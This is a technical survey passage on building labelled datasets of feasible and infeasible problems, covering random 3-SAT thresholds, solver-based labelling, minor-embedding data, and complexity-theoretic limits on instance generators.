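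BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, contains false statements in ordinary mathematical English. A language model alters recent competition problems so that they ask for a proof of something false, and an expert reviews and refines the altered problems. Such statements can be subtler and more varied than a theorem with a missing condition, but no program has checked that they are false. Expert review makes the labels accurate enough for a benchmark, but reviewing half a million training problems would be expensive. Without review, the error rate could be high, as it was for Shi and colleagues' rewritten problems.

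Some edits to a theorem's English statement are certain to make it false, without a new proof. If the original solution proves that the smallest possible value is 7, the same solution refutes the claim that it is 8. Dropping a condition doesn't guarantee a false statement, because the old proof doesn't cover the new cases.

### Accepting either a proof or a disproof

A system that accepts both proofs and disproofs doesn't need the label beforehand. In h1, a model works on a Lean file, gets error messages and continues until an external checker accepts its answer or the budget runs out. Where the benchmark supports it, the checker also accepts a disproof. Moalla and colleagues used h1 to run existing models and did not train any, but the same check could serve as a training reward. A false report of infeasibility would then get no reward, since a true statement has no disproof.

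Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 open problems from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean, and it settled eight. It also found short disproofs of several statements that people had translated into Lean incorrectly. For example, the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis and was therefore false, although Perelman had proved the conjecture itself. These mistranslated statements are natural examples of what Li and colleagues produce artificially, and a system that could only submit proofs would have used its whole budget on them without success.

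The format can't identify statements that have neither a proof nor a disproof. Proving one is infeasible, but the checker couldn't distinguish a model that correctly reported this from one that had simply failed.

### What could give the false statements away

The form of the question can reveal the answer. Li and colleagues' prompt asks for a concrete example that proves a statement of the form "there is an x such that…". This always signals that the model should look for a counterexample, so it never has to judge whether the original claim is true. Their training therefore teaches the model how to disprove a statement, but not how to recognize when it should try to.

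A fairer format would ask for a proof or a disproof every time and balance the forms. This is easy, because negating a statement with a known label gives another with the opposite label. In Lean, dividing a natural number by 0 gives 0, so one theorem yields four instances:

| Statement about natural numbers | Label |
|---|---|
| For every positive *n*, *n*/*n* = 1 | true |
| For some positive *n*, *n*/*n* ≠ 1 | false |
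| For every *n*, *n*/*n* = 1 | false |
| For some *n*, *n*/*n* ≠ 1 | true |

Neither "every" nor "positive" alone predicts the label. A rule that uses both words would still label all four correctly, so the set also needs statements that break this pattern. Dropping a redundant hypothesis from a theorem produces such a statement. For example, "For every *n*, removing the first of *n* copies of x leaves *n* − 1 copies" seems to lack a condition, but it is true in Isabelle. Without such examples, a model could learn that any statement with an unguarded division or an unguarded first element is false.

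Counterexamples to mutated theorems also tend to be degenerate. If the generator drops the hypothesis that a natural number *n* is positive, any counterexample must violate that hypothesis, so the only possible one is *n* = 0. Trying 0 and the empty list first is sensible, but it would not help with Euler's conjecture that a fifth power is never the sum of four positive fifth powers. The smallest counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, is easy to check with a calculator, but testing values up to 10 would not find it.

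Degenerate cases also often depend on the proof assistant's conventions. Someone reading the English sentence about removing the first of *n* copies might object that an empty list has no first element. So a label that is certain in Isabelle or Lean may become debatable when someone translates the statement into words.

The best models of Li and colleagues settled 54.1% of the validation problems within nine attempts. The rest are a mixture, in unknown proportions, of true statements and false ones whose counterexamples are hard to find or verify. Discarding these unsettled problems biases the training set towards easier false statements, which the models could already refute. Planting contradictions avoids this bias.

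Labelling the leftovers as true would be worse, although it would often be right for simple statements. IsaCoSy, a program that generates equations about functions such as list operations, uses Quickcheck to discard false ones and then tries to prove the rest. In one theory, it left 46 equations neither refuted nor proved. According to Bulwahn, its developers picked 20 at random and proved them all by hand. This suggests most of the other 26 are true too, but a few could be false.

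## Sampling freely and letting an exact solver assign the label

In free sampling, the generator draws instances at random without aiming for either label, and an exact solver then determines which have a solution. Gal and colleagues describe this as the conventional way to build a dataset of formulas. It produces both classes by the same process. A generator that plants a contradiction or edits a solvable instance treats the classes differently, which can introduce telltale differences between them.

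When instances are sampled freely and labelled afterwards by an exact solver, the generator's choices can't depend on the label. Any average difference between feasible and infeasible instances must therefore come from the problem itself. The generator plants neither a small core with a recognisable shape nor a solution. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, note that planting a solution tends to make formulas easy.

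The argument only works if both labels are common under the same settings. If a dataset mixes 100-variable formulas that have 300 clauses with others that have 600, counting clauses predicts almost every label, as it does for the SATLIB formulas. The generator therefore has to use settings that make the two labels about equally likely.

### The threshold of random 3-SAT

A generator writes each clause of a random 3-SAT formula by drawing three different variables and negating each with probability ½. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has 2^*n* × (7/8)^*m* solutions on average. This average drops below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable, and beyond that point almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable.

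The change comes earlier, while the average number of solutions is still high. At 100 variables and 428 clauses, a formula has about 190,000 solutions on average, yet roughly half of the formulas have none, and the other half have enough to keep the average high.

As formulas get larger, the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable becomes more abrupt. Mathematicians long conjectured that it settles at one fixed ratio of clauses to variables for each clause length. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reports that Carenini proved this in 2026 and that OpenAI followed shortly afterwards with another proof. The exact ratio for three-literal clauses is still unproved, but a calculation from statistical physics puts it near 4.267. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that random formulas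 with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost always unsatisfiable once they are large enough. The proof is formalised in Lean. The lower bound is much weaker, at 3.52.

Small formulas need more clauses per variable to reach the halfway point. Generators usually follow a formula that Crawford and Auton fitted to experiments in 1996:

*m* = 4.258*n* + 58.26*n*^(−2/3)

This gives about 55 clauses for 10 variables (5.5 per variable), 175 for 40 variables (4.4) and 853 for 200 (4.27). In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) tested the fit on 21 sets of 1,000 formulas with 100 to 600 variables. On average, 50.2% of the formulas in a set were satisfiable.

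The clause-to-variable ratio matters more for larger formulas. Zhang and colleagues plotted the transition at 75 variables using MiniSat, and at that size the satisfiable share falls gradually, so a few extra clauses have little effect. Formulas with 100,000 variables and 420,000 clauses are only slightly below the threshold, but almost all of them are satisfiable, and they are much easier to solve than formulas at the threshold.

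### How G4SATBench uses the threshold

*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) generates 3-SAT instances at three levels, with 10 to 40, 40 to 200 and 200 to 300 variables. It uses Crawford and Auton's formula to calculate the number of clauses from the number of variables, so neither number helps predict the label. The solver CaDiCaL supplies the labels, and DRAT-trim, a program that checks proofs of unsatisfiability, identifies the clauses used in each proof.

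The benchmark applies the same idea to other problems, such as deciding whether a graph contains *k* points that are all joined to one another. The generator sets the probability of an edge so that a random graph contains one such group on average. With ten points and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible triangles, so each edge should appear with probability about 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is roughly 1/120.

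The benchmark's results on core prediction support the claim that freely sampled formulas have no small, recognisable core. In this task, networks predict which variables belong to the core of an unsatisfiable formula. On 3-SAT formulas with 40 to 200 variables, all seven networks scored 99.65%. The identical scores suggest that they all labelled every variable as part of the core, and that this was nearly always right. By comparison, Gal and colleagues' planted 3-SAT core involves only three variables.

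Predicting the label was harder. Seven networks reached 94 to 96% accuracy on the smallest formulas and 83 to 85% on the middle level. To test whether the networks refute formulas as solvers do, Li, Guo and Si added clauses that a solver had derived during its search, which make a formula much easier to refute. NeuroSAT trained on ordinary formulas still got only about 85% of the middle level right. Training on formulas with the added clauses raised this to about 97%. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks learn something like a greedy search for a solution, as Selsam and colleagues had found with one-edit pairs.

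### Statistics that predict the label anyway

Free sampling removes artifacts but not every shortcut. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 61 quick-to-compute features of each formula, none of which could solve it. The classifier's accuracy was mostly between 70 and 75%, and did not appear to fall as the formulas grew.

Just two of the features gave most of that accuracy. The first is how evenly each variable's occurrences divide between negated and unnegated. If x appears ten times without "not" and three times with it, setting x to true satisfies ten clauses, so formulas with uneven signs are more likely to be satisfiable. The second comes from solving the formula as a linear program in which variables can take any value between 0 and 1. If some variables end up much closer to a whole number than others, the formula is more likely to be satisfiable. A rule with three outcomes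 based on these two features was right more than 65% of the time at every size, although Xu and colleagues had fitted it only to 100-variable formulas.

Neural networks do better still. Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, sampled 5,000 satisfiable and 5,000 unsatisfiable formulas at each of 11 sizes. Their best network labelled 84% of the 600-variable formulas correctly, and a network trained only on 100-variable formulas labelled 81% of them correctly. Solvers need hours for 600-variable formulas, while these networks take time proportional to the formula's length, so they can hardly be refuting the unsatisfiable ones.

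These regularities are real properties of random 3-SAT formulas, not artifacts of the generator, but learning them may be useless for a formula from a circuit or a timetable. Cameron and colleagues also tried a convolutional network, which reads a formula like an image and so depends on the order of clauses and variables. Its accuracy never exceeded 50.5%, a result as ambiguous as the LSTM's failure on one-edit pairs.

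### Harvesting subproblems of real formulas

Instances can also be made by breaking existing problems into smaller ones, instead of using a random generator. Selsam and Bjørner (2019) did this in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*. They wanted to train a network on unsatisfiable problems like those solvers face in practice, but all the SAT competitions together had produced only about a thousand.

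They started with a queue of competition problems and a few hundred hard scheduling problems, and had hundreds of processes work through it:

1. A process takes a problem from the queue and runs the solver Z3 on it for up to 60 seconds.
2. If Z3 finds a solution, the process discards the problem.
3. If Z3 proves that there is none, DRAT-trim checks the proof and reports which clauses it used. The problem and the variables in those clauses become a training example.
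4. If Z3 runs out of time, the process chooses a variable and puts two smaller problems back in the queue, one with the variable set to true and one with it set to false.

Setting x to true removes the clause (x or a), which is now satisfied, and shortens (not x or b) to (b). Repeated splitting eventually makes the pieces small enough for Z3. Each process produced roughly one example a minute, and Selsam and Bjørner stopped at 150,000, which would take a single process about 104 days.

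Every label is backed by a checked proof, but the variety of the examples is less certain. If the chosen variable plays no part in the contradiction, both halves have the same core, and the dataset gains two nearly identical examples. The examples are also easy by design, since Z3 refuted each one within a minute. Even so, the solver Glucose solved 20% more of the hard scheduling problems within an hour when the network trained on these examples guided which variables it tried first. This was a favourable test, because the training data included easy pieces of those same problems. The gain was 11% on the 2018 competition, which was not in the training data.

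Training a model to recognise infeasibility would also require the satisfiable problems that this procedure discards. Simply keeping them would let the model take a shortcut. Every piece of an unsatisfiable problem is unsatisfiable, so satisfiable pieces can come only from satisfiable originals, and the model could learn to recognise the original instead of judging the piece. Using only satisfiable originals would be safer, because the same original can supply both labels. If a variable x is true in every solution, setting it to true leaves a satisfiable piece and setting it to false leaves an unsatisfiable one.

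### Fitting a problem onto a quantum chip

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, used an exact solver to label training data for a language model. Their main task is minor-embedding, which comes from quantum computing. On some quantum chips, each qubit connects to only a few others. To run a problem whose variables interact in a different pattern, an engineer has to represent each variable by a connected group of qubits, called a chain. Chains must not overlap, and if two variables interact, at least one connection must link their chains.

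For example, suppose three variables all interact with one another, and the chip has four qubits connected in a ring. The engineer can assign qubit 1 to the first variable, qubit 2 to the second, and qubits 3 and 4 together to the third. Four variables that all interact would need six connections, but the ring has only four, so no embedding exists.

Long chains are unreliable, so Wang and colleagues allow at most three qubits per chain. An infeasible instance is therefore one without an embedding *under this limit*, which the prompt states. They first list every connected group of up to three qubits. Their integer program then has an unknown for each combination of a variable and a chain, which is 1 if the variable uses that chain and 0 otherwise. The constraints are:

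- Each variable uses exactly one chain.
- Each qubit belongs to at most one of the chosen chains.
- If a variable uses chain C, every variable it interacts with must use a chain that has a connection to C.

The solver Gurobi searches for the embedding with the fewest qubits. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding an embedding, the instance is infeasible. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding feasibility remains NP-complete even when the list of chains is part of the input, so some instances will always take very long. However, of the infeasible instances that either this program or an older one could settle in 60 seconds, this program settled all and the older one settled 6.2%.

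### Proving infeasibility by counting

Before calling Gurobi, Wang and colleagues apply a quick test based on counting. Suppose no qubit has more than *D* connections. A chain of *s* qubits then has at most *sD* connection ends. Holding the chain together takes at least *s* − 1 connections, each of which uses up two ends, so at most *s*(*D* − 2) + 2 connections can lead out of the chain. With *D* = 6, one qubit can serve up to 6 neighbours, two can serve 10 and three can serve 14. This gives the smallest possible chain for each variable, and the instance is infeasible if any of the following holds:

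- Some variable needs a chain longer than the limit.
- The smallest possible chains together need more qubits than the chip has.
- The connections inside these chains, plus one for each interaction, exceed the number of connections on the chip.

One chip layout in the dataset has 24 qubits, 56 connections and *D* = 6. A problem with 13 variables, each interacting with eight others, doesn't fit on it. The problem has only 52 interactions, but each variable needs at least two qubits, so it needs at least 26 qubits.

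The test is a sound proof of infeasibility and saves the solver a lot of work, but it's unclear how many infeasible labels a model could predict from such counts alone. In a run on 20,000 instances, the test and Gurobi together certified 4,816 as infeasible. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of these the test caught, but it didn't catch them all, because Gurobi proved some instances infeasible that had passed the test. The data are public, so anyone could find the number by applying the three conditions to the infeasible instances.

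This matters because the prompt already contains much of the information needed for counting. It lists every interaction and connection, and for each point it gives the two best-connected neighbours and how many connections each has. Learning to count would be worthwhile if the model then gave the count as its reason, but the training answers for infeasible instances are just the word "no".

### Right labels without solutions

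Wang and colleagues built 10,000 instances for minor-embedding, about half of them infeasible, and another 10,000 for colouring graphs with three colours. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reply with either a solution or "no", without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of feasible and infeasible test instances that each model labelled correctly. When the fine-tuned model gives eight answers, any valid solution among them counts as "yes", and otherwise the majority answer is used.

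| Model | Embedding, feasible | Embedding, infeasible | 3-colouring, feasible | 3-colouring, infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.2 | 36.0 | 26.9 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.0 | 67.0 | 1.3 | 99.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 42.4 | 100 | 23.5 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 95.8 | 5.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 55.0 | 100 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned 8B, one answer | 98.0 | 99.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
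| Fine-tuned 8B, eight answers | 100 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 81.9 |

With a single answer, the fine-tuned model labels 98.5% of the embedding instances correctly. The general models mostly tend to answer "no". GPT-5.2 gets nearly all the uncolourable graphs right because it calls almost every graph uncolourable, and its overall accuracy is 50.4%, about what a fixed answer would score. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite bias on formulas, so a model's default answer seems to depend on the task. On larger instances, GPT-5.2 and Grok often wrote less before answering "infeasible", which Wang and colleagues interpret as skipping the search. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

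The fine-tuned model usually labelled feasible instances correctly but rarely solved them. It labelled 98.0% of the feasible embedding instances correctly but wrote a valid embedding for only 11.2%. For colouring, the figures were 83.8% and 2.3%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning said "yes" to only 28.3% of the colourable graphs, but it gave a valid colouring for 24.3%, so most of its "yes" answers came with a valid colouring. The fine-tuned model seems to judge from general features whether an instance is likely to be solvable. It has little opportunity to work out a solution first, because it must begin its answer with "yes" or "no" straight after reading the instance.

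For colouring, one such feature is the average number of edges at each point. Wang and colleagues drew random graphs in which this average ranges from 3.0 to 5.2. Large random graphs change from mostly colourable to mostly uncolourable at about 4.7, so the average reveals much of the label. This is the same problem as mixing formulas with 300 and 600 clauses, even though a single random process produced all the graphs. The minor-embedding data have a similar weakness, since the number of variables ranges from about a fifth of the number of qubits up to the full number, and larger problems are harder to fit. Wang and colleagues compared their model with other language models and with Gurobi, but not with a rule that only counts points and edges, which might do nearly as well.

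They also tested the model on instances from other distributions. For embedding, they used problem graphs made of clusters and a different chip layout, Pegasus, which has more connections per qubit. The model still recognised 99.8% of the feasible instances but only 75.6% of the infeasible ones. A model that had learned to compare the problem's interactions with the chip's connections could make this kind of error, because it would overestimate what a better-connected chip can hold. However, the training data did include some densely connected random chips, so this explanation is only a guess.

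Accuracy on infeasible instances hardly changed, at 81.6%, on graph-colouring problems from two new families of graphs. But Wang and colleagues had planted four-cliques in some of these graphs to get enough uncolourable ones, so the result partly measures how well the model detects a clique.

### The price of an exact label

Xu and colleagues measured how long an exact solver takes on random 3-SAT at the threshold. Beyond 200 variables, the median time grew by a factor of about 2.3 for every 25 variables added, or roughly 28 for every 100. At 600 variables the median was 10 hours. At that rate, 10,000 labels would take more than 11 years of processor time, while the solver-free construction of Gal and colleagues takes milliseconds.

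Unsatisfiable formulas tend to take longer to solve than satisfiable ones, so a time limit is more likely to leave them unsolved. Of Xu and colleagues' 1,000 formulas with 600 variables, 117 remained unsolved after 10 hours. A second program, which can find solutions but can't prove that none exists, also failed on them in five further runs of 10 hours each. Xu and colleagues then treated all 117 as unsatisfiable. This is a reasonable guess, since the second program had needed less than a hundredth of that time for any 600-variable formula it did solve, but it isn't a proof. These formulas would make up nearly a quarter of the unsatisfiable ones at that size. Xu and colleagues invite readers who are uncomfortable with this to ignore their results for 575 variables and above.

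### What a time limit removes

The usual alternative is to drop unsolved instances. All remaining labels are then correct, but the dataset loses its hardest cases and keeps no record of them. In *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* (2000), Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues complained that filtering with an exact solver can't produce instances beyond that solver's reach. They needed hard *satisfiable* instances to test search programs, so they built a generator that produces only those. The problem is worse for infeasible instances, because a lucky guess at a solution can't establish their label.

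Wang and colleagues ran Gurobi for up to 60 seconds on each of 20,000 instances. On the same instances, they ran minorminer, a fast program that looks for embeddings but can't prove that none exists. Gurobi found embeddings for 5,281 instances and minorminer for 6,947, including 4,842 that both solved, so 7,386 instances were feasible. Gurobi proved another 4,816 infeasible, which left about 7,800, or 39%, without a label.

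Minorminer showed that 2,105 of the instances Gurobi could not solve were feasible, but nothing could identify the infeasible instances among the rest. Every labelled instance that was too hard for Gurobi is therefore feasible. A model could learn from this that instances which look difficult but not plainly impossible have solutions, and then miss the infeasible instances that are hardest to recognise. This may have contributed to the 75.6%.

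A dataset builder can reduce the bias by applying the same standard to both labels, for example by excluding instances that a heuristic solved but the exact solver did not. This discards valid labels, and it still favours feasible instances, which solvers tend to decide sooner. Staying at sizes where the solver always finishes avoids the bias completely. Cameron and colleagues' formulas with 300 variables and nearly 1,280 clauses took only several seconds each to solve.

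Splitting, which Selsam and Bjørner use, is the only one of these remedies that can recover the hard instances. If a solver refutes both halves of a problem, the two proofs together refute the whole, so an instance that times out can still get a label. The total work can still grow exponentially with instance size, and Selsam and Bjørner stopped their run with problems left in the queue because some of the originals might never have finished in a reasonable time.

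## The argument that fast generators cannot cover the hard cases

Planting, editing and free sampling all miss some infeasible instances, and sceptics argue that better engineering can't close the gap. A fast generator that never mislabels an instance can't produce infinitely many of the infeasible ones. This theorem assumes that NP ≠ coNP, which is unproved.

### The generator's choices are a certificate

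Sanchis (1990), in *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems*, studied procedures that take a length *n*, make a series of arbitrary choices and output an instance of that length. Such a procedure must output only instances with the desired label, and must be able to reach every such instance through some series of choices. Sanchis proved that no such procedure for unsatisfiable formulas runs in polynomial time unless NP = coNP.

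Suppose a fast procedure could produce every unsatisfiable formula and no satisfiable ones. To prove that a formula F has no solution, someone could write down the choices that lead the procedure to F. A reader could then run the procedure with those choices, get F, and know that F is unsatisfiable. A fast procedure makes few choices, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of this kind, which would make NP equal to coNP.

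For example, Serrano and colleagues' generator grows a contradiction backwards by choosing splits, and the list of those splits is a resolution proof.

Satisfiable formulas don't have this problem, because a generator can produce any of them by planting a solution. A training set that combines planted solutions with planted contradictions can therefore include any satisfiable formula, but only those unsatisfiable formulas with short refutations. A model could learn to classify every formula without a short refutation as satisfiable, and no training example would be a counterexample.

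### From missing instances to an easier task

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) applied this reasoning to machine learning in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*. Their results concern NP-hard problems, such as satisfiability. A problem is NP-hard if a fast program can translate every problem in NP into it while preserving the answers. They define a sampler as a randomised program that outputs instances with correct labels. A sampler is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and complete if every instance above some length has a nonzero chance of appearing. Their first theorem is that no sampler for an NP-hard problem is both efficient and complete unless NP = coNP.

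They also proved something about the instances that an efficient sampler *does* produce. Telling the feasible ones from the infeasible ones is not itself an NP-hard task. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any instance the sampler can output, along with the random bits that lead to it.
2. A checking program runs the sampler again and supplies those bits wherever the sampler would draw random ones.
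3. If the same instance comes out with the label "infeasible", the label must be right, since the sampler never mislabels. The same check works for "feasible".
4. Both labels therefore have short certificates, so the task is in NP and in coNP.
5. Now suppose the task were NP-hard. A fast program could then translate any unsatisfiable formula into an infeasible instance that the sampler can output, and the random bits behind that instance would prove the formula unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would again have a short certificate.

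Nobody has to know or store the random bits, because the argument only needs them to exist.

A generator can make a problem much easier without anyone intending it. Yehuda and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a graph contains *k* points that are all joined to one another. This problem is NP-complete in general, but if a generator produced only planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, a model would never need to look for more than four such points, because no planar graph contains five.

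The limit also applies to generators that label a few examples with an exact solver and then rewrite them in ways that preserve the label. The checking program can store the fixed set of solved examples, and the random bits record how they were rewritten. Yehuda and colleagues built such a generator for database queries, and their network did much worse on queries from other sources than on the generator's own. They call this a "Catch-22" because even with the right model and training method, nobody could feasibly obtain the data to train it.

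They describe the sampled task as strictly easier than the original, which is true only in a limited sense. The problems in both NP and coNP include linear inequalities, which solvers decide quickly, but also the question of whether a large number has a prime factor below some limit. A list of the number's prime factors is a short certificate for either answer, but much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of finding that list, so a problem that isn't NP-hard can still be very hard. The result also covers only translations that turn each formula into a single instance. It doesn't exclude methods that decide a formula using the answers to many instances, some of which the sampler can't produce.

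### A label in the first digit

Yehuda and colleagues also describe a problem for which every fast (polynomial-time) generator would produce worthless training data. They start from a set of rare strings. For any given polynomial-time program, the chance that a string it outputs belongs to the set shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. They construct the set using a theorem that slower randomised programs can output strings that faster ones almost never do.

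The new problem puts one digit in front of each string, and the answer depends on the digit and on whether the rest is rare:

| First digit | Rest of the string is ordinary | Rest of the string is rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 0 | no | yes |

A fast generator hardly ever outputs a rare string, so nearly all its examples belong in the middle column, where the first digit gives the answer. A model can score almost perfectly on them by reading only that digit. The full problem is still at least as hard as recognising rare strings, because anyone who can solve it can check whether a string is rare by putting a 0 in front of it and solving the result.

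The theorem is that this problem is NP-hard, but the proof seems to have a gap. It depends on the claim that recognising rare strings is NP-hard, but the paper's appendix contains no proof of this. If recognising them were NP-hard, a fast program could translate satisfiable formulas into rare strings and unsatisfiable formulas into ordinary ones. A generator could then plant solutions in some formulas and contradictions in others, translate them all and put a 0 in front of each. Every example would start with 0, so the first digit would not indicate the label. It is therefore better to treat the theorem as unproved.

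The flaw it describes can still occur with a particular generator. If every infeasible formula in a training set contains Gal and colleagues' eight-clause core, then looking for that core identifies infeasible formulas as well as reading the first digit does. Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that, for many NP-hard problems, every generator has a milder version of this flaw. A result from cryptography gives good reason to think that some generators for satisfiability avoid it.

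### What the theorems leave open

Completeness depends only on which instances a generator can output, however rarely. A generator that misses one formula of each length is incomplete, though the omission would go unnoticed. A generator that outputs all the difficult formulas with a combined probability of one in 2^1000 can be complete, but in practice no training set would contain any of them.

*Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) does consider frequencies. It points out that a generator only has to solve the instances it generates itself, which may be easier than solving instances from elsewhere. Karg and colleagues require the generated instances to resemble a given distribution, and they prove that under this requirement one type of generator, which they call Monte Carlo, can exist only for problems in co-AM. This class is similar to coNP, except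 that the program checking a certificate may make random choices. Few researchers expect satisfiability to be in co-AM, so this result gives the sceptics some support on frequencies too.

The theorems of Yehuda and colleagues also require labels that are never wrong, so they do not cover generators with a negligible error rate. For example, a generator could draw random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and 1,000 clauses and label them all unsatisfiable without checking. The average number of solutions is 2^50 × (7/8)^1000, so fewer than one formula in 10^42 has a solution. Every unsatisfiable formula of this size can appear, and a labelling error is much less likely than a hardware fault. However, these labels are not proofs, and the satisfiable formulas in the training set would have to come from another generator, which might leave artifacts.

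NP-hardness describes the worst cases. As Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Yehuda and colleagues likewise accept that an easier subproblem is enough for many applications.

Slow solvers are exempt too, since the theorems cover only polynomial-time generators. Solvers often label instances small enough to fit in a language model's prompt in milliseconds, so for these the exemption makes the argument almost irrelevant. But the exemption disappears once the solver has a time limit that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance. The sampler and solver together are then an efficient generator, so they must miss some instances. Wang and colleagues' solver left 39% of minor-embedding instances unlabelled, which shows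 how large the loss can be in practice, although the theorems do not predict its size.

Yehuda and colleagues exempt training methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning. This helps with feasible instances, but a program can reward the model for reporting that no solution exists only if the program has the label or receives a proof. Requiring a proof from the model, as h1 does with disproofs, removes the need for labels. But the model can then earn a reward only on instances with proofs short enough for it to write, so training again leaves out the same infeasible instances.

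The infeasible instances that fast generators miss are a small loss if the model has to justify its reports, because an instance without a short proof of infeasibility has no short justification to learn. They matter more for a model that only gives a verdict, since it may classify them as feasible.

### A fast generator whose labels nobody can guess

A one-way permutation is a function that is easy to compute, hard to reverse, and never gives the same output for two different inputs. The function behind RSA, a widely used encryption method, is a likely example. It raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a product of two secret primes.

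Even if f is hard to reverse, f(x) might reveal useful facts about x. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found a single bit that stays hidden. For x written in binary and a random string *r* of the same length, the bit is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in the positions where *r* has a one, and 0 otherwise. They proved that no efficient program, given f(x) and *r*, can guess this bit noticeably better than a coin flip. Trevisan (2002), in *Notes for Lecture 14*, states the theorem for one-way permutations.

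Goldreich and Levin were not writing about training data, but a generator of labelled instances follows from their theorem in a few steps:

1. Draw x and *r* at random and compute y = f(x).
2. Publish y and *r*, and keep x secret.
3. Ask whether some x′ exists with f(x′) = y and hidden bit 1.
4. Label the instance feasible if the hidden bit of x is 1, and infeasible if it is 0.

The label is always right because x is the only input that f maps to y. The generator never searches, and x is a short certificate for either label.

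A toy version uses the remainder of x³ after division by 15, which differs for every x from 0 to 14. Let x = 7, or 0111 in binary. Since 7³ = 343, the remainder is 13. If *r* is 0100, it selects one digit of x, which is a one, so the number of selected ones is odd and the instance is feasible. If *r* is 0110, it selects two ones, and the instance is infeasible. The two instances differ in one digit of *r*, so they are a one-edit pair. Anyone can solve this version by trying all 15 numbers. With a 600-digit divisor, the question still fits on a page, but nobody has published a practical way to answer it on an ordinary computer.

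These questions can also be written as formulas whose variables are the digits of x′ and the intermediate results of the calculation. The clauses require each step to be correct and the hidden bit to be 1. Only the clauses that fix y and r change from one instance to the next, so counting clauses doesn't help answer the questions.

The labels are hard to guess because a program that guessed them well could be used to reverse f. If the program were always right, running it on the strings 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 would give the digits of x one at a time. Now suppose it is right for only 90% of the strings *r*. We can run it on a random *r*, then on the same *r* with one digit flipped. The two correct labels differ exactly when x has a one in that position, and both answers are right at least 80% of the time. Repeating this with other random strings and taking a majority vote gives the digit.

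This method fails at 51% accuracy because too many pairs contain a wrong answer. Goldreich and Levin's algorithm builds x digit by digit and keeps a list of beginnings that fit the program's guesses well enough. They proved that the list stays short, so the algorithm can test every candidate at the end by applying f. Any efficient program with a noticeable advantage over chance could therefore be used to reverse f, which is impossible if f is one-way.

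This doesn't contradict Yehuda and colleagues, since both labels have short certificates. But it shows that a generator can be fast, balanced and always right without leaving a shortcut that an efficient model could use. A satisfiability training set made this way would have no giveaway like the first digit.

The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. According to Basu and Sabin, most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, but confidence in particular functions has weakened. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). It is unclear which systems the agencies meant. Experts noted that an Anthropic result on another type of cryptography, published days earlier, did not affect RSA.

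### Free of shortcuts and useless for training

These instances would be very poor training data, because no efficient learner could distinguish their labels from random ones. A large network could memorise the labels it had seen, but it would score 50% on new instances however long it trained. Reinforcement learning would do no better, because answering "feasible" or "infeasible" would earn the same reward on average. Long written reasoning wouldn't help either, unless the model could invert f.

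A good dataset therefore needs both an absence of shortcuts and a legitimate way to find the answer that the model can discover and carry out. Chance-level accuracy, like that of Selsam and colleagues' LSTM on one-edit pairs, can occur both on a well-designed dataset and on one that no model could learn from.

Revealing part of the secret makes the cryptographic instances easier. If the generator reveals all but ten bits of x, only 1,024 candidates remain, and a model can compute f for each one. The number of hidden bits sets the difficulty precisely. But the model would mostly practise careful arithmetic and exhaustive search, and it would see few of the contradictions that make a timetable or a delivery plan impossible.

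### Hard for oneself or hard for someone else

In one sense, hard instances don't require a generator as elaborate as the cryptographic one. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) showed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that if any fast generator produces NP instances that are hard on average, then some NP problem is also hard on average when its instances are drawn uniformly at random.

The proof converts the output of an arbitrary generator into strings that look random. Suppose the generator turns a random seed into an instance x. A hash function scrambles x into a shorter string. The new problem presents this string and asks for a seed whose instance has the same hash, along with a solution to that instance. If the hash has the right length, there is a reasonable chance that only x fits, and then solving the new problem also solves x. The right length depends on how often the generator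 produces x, which may be impossible to calculate, so the method guesses the length and tries again if necessary. Hashes of the right length are also distributed almost uniformly, so an algorithm that quickly solves the new problem for most random strings would solve most of the generator's instances too.

This is somewhat reassuring for people who sample freely, but it doesn't apply to the distributions they use. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) describes the problem in the theorem as "somewhat artificial" and calls applying the theory to natural distributions an outstanding open question. Random 3-SAT instances could still be easier on average than those from a cleverly designed generator.

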